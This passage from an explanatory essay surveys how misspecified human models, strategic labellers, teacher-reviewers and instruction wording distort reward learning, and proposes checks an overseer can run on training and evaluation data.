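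This gives designers a simple limit for instructed detours. Suppose that going straight on is best at a junction, and a teacher takes the side path in four recordings out of ten to show that it is safe. The learner will still learn that straight on is best. If the teacher takes the side path in six out of ten, the learner will wrongly learn that the side path is best, and more recordings will only strengthen this error.

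Recovering the full ranking of behaviours, which matters when the best option is unavailable, is much harder. People have to follow the noisy-rationality formula exactly, although the learner may be wrong about β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for maximum causal entropy, another common model, in which people seek reward while keeping their actions varied. The learner can be wrong about how strongly people favour variety and still recover the ranking, but it can't be wrong about anything else in the model.

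These results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure how differently two reward functions rank behaviours, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if people's behaviour differs even slightly from what the usual noisy models predict, the learned reward function can be almost as wrong as possible. If the learner is slightly wrong about how much people discount later rewards, or about how actions affect the world, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

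A person who takes the pavement 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically. Yet the formula gives them opposite preferences, and the 2024 measure counts that as a complete disagreement. The mistake hardly matters if both people are nearly indifferent, but it matters a great deal if they care and can't show it, like the person who is too busy keeping a coffee cup upright to avoid the laptop.

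Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones, which doesn't show whether the learner has the right preferences. A learner that infers −0.01 for an action worth 0.01 has a small error but reverses the preference, while one that multiplies every reward by 100 has a large error but keeps the ranking the same. They add that real data rarely single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often their condition on action probabilities holds.

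The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Hong and colleagues limit the average error when behaviour is regular, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function. A designer can sometimes get closer to the first case by ruling out some reward functions in advance, as Ho and colleagues did when they allowed no coloured tile to be worth more than zero. This helps only if it doesn't rule out the true reward function.

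Hong and colleagues set aside their worst case because people's biases aren't aimed at the recorded actions. A teacher, however, chooses those actions for their effect on the learner, which is another reason for caution. Choosing actions this way is useful when the teacher is honest and understands the learner, but someone with other aims can do the same.

### People who use the channel for their own ends

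Instructions can make it easier to manipulate a learner, because telling people how it interprets their behavior also tells them how to steer it. People can also do this without instructions, as Twitter users did when they turned the chatbot Tay racist in 2016. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators can act strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers. The paper therefore treats data collection as mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests.

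Suppose five people share a robot and each wants it to keep a different distance from a laptop: 10, 12, 14, 16 and 28 cm. If the robot uses the average of what they report, it will keep 16 cm away. The fifth person can report 88 instead of 28, which raises the average to 28, the distance they want. If the robot uses the median, the middle value, it will keep 14 cm away whether the fifth person reports 28 or 88.

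Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for preference labels. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The researchers prove that two existing methods for combining different people's labels are not strategyproof. Under one of these methods, a single dishonest labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about something that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

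Their main result is that preventing this can greatly reduce the average benefit to labellers. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit for *k* labellers, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof draws on a classic theorem about voting, which shows that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can pick an option that suits most voters badly.

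The researchers avoid the worst case by assuming that each person's reward function is a weighted sum of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates every labeller's weights, takes the median for each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If each labeller's comparisons cover the possible behaviours well, the limit on what someone can gain by lying roughly halves each time the number of labels quadruples. With many labellers and enough labels from each, the system also approaches the best possible policy.

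This is theory, and the paper reports no experiments with people or language models. The definition considers one labeller who changes their answers while everyone else's stay the same, so it gives no protection against a group working toward a common aim. If three of the five people at the laptop agreed to report 88, the median would be 88. The median also ignores how strongly people feel, which is a drawback if the fifth person has a good reason for wanting more distance.

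### Teachers who become reviewers

Developers may ask the people who taught a system to review it, because those people know the task. These reviewers may keep the habits they formed while teaching, just as people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after the training ended. If they learned to reward caution, they may approve of excessive caution in the finished model because it now seems normal to them.

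A second reviewer is supposed to catch what the first one misses. If two people each overlook a certain fault 30% of the time, independently, they will both overlook it 9% of the time. If the same training makes them overlook it in the same cases, they will both overlook it 30% of the time, and the second review adds nothing.

Teaching and reviewing can also call for different judgements. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people who label behaviour for training should usually judge it by what the machine will be able to do after training, which may be less than perfect but better than what it does now. A reviewer deciding whether to release the machine has to judge what it actually does. Someone used to making allowances for later improvement could let a dangerous manoeuvre pass.

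No study seems to have tested whether teaching an AI makes people worse at reviewing it, and it might make them better. When people could see what a simulated character expected, some got a more realistic idea of what it couldn't learn. The simplest precaution is to include some reviewers who have never taught the system or read its guidelines. They will know less about the task, so they should work alongside the teachers.

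### Checks an overseer can run

The easiest check is to store the exact instruction with every demonstration or label. A learner can then use a different human model for each instruction, and an auditor can see what people were asked to do. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a reason to think this would help. In its simulations, wrongly treating biased people as noisily rational did far more damage than the biases did when the robot knew about them. But the record won't include informal advice or changes people make on their own, and it can't show whether anyone read or understood the instruction.

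Assigning instructions at random shows what their wording changes, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) shows that this is practical. The study randomly assigned people to five versions of a task of labelling hate speech and offensive language, then trained separate language models on each version's labels. The version considerably affected how much people labelled as hateful or offensive and what the models predicted. Random assignment can't reveal the effect of something every group shares, such as people knowing that an AI will learn from them, or show which version is right.

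To find out whether a test shares the bias of the training data, an overseer needs data on how people behave without instruction. A small sample can be enough. With 100 independent labels, an agreement rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it can be distinguished from 85%. These people should not have taught the system before, because habits from teaching can persist. A low score would suggest that the model depends on the guidelines, but it could also mean that people's habits fall short of what they want. People who know they are being recorded may also behave slightly differently from usual.

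A more demanding check is to learn a reward function under each of two wordings and compare them. This can reveal a change in what the machine learns that may not be visible in the labels alone, since people can conform to a formula without improving the learned reward. The overseer should compare how the two functions rank the same behaviours, because functions that assign similar values can still rank behaviours in opposite orders. Some disagreement will be due to chance. If reward functions learned from two halves of the data for one wording disagree on 6% of comparisons, and those for the two wordings disagree on 20%, the wording probably matters. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both wordings may contain the same mistake.

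Finally, an overseer can start with a literal learner and then compare it with one that assumes people were teaching. Any conclusion that appears only with the second learner depends on that assumption and needs other evidence. The comparison will miss errors that both learners make, and a literal learner can still mistake emphasis for a preference. To look for the worst cases, Skalse and Abate's 2022 result suggests asking demonstrators what they would do in each recorded situation if nobody were learning from them. Where the answer differs from what they most often did in the recordings, a literal learner is likely to have learned the wrong action.
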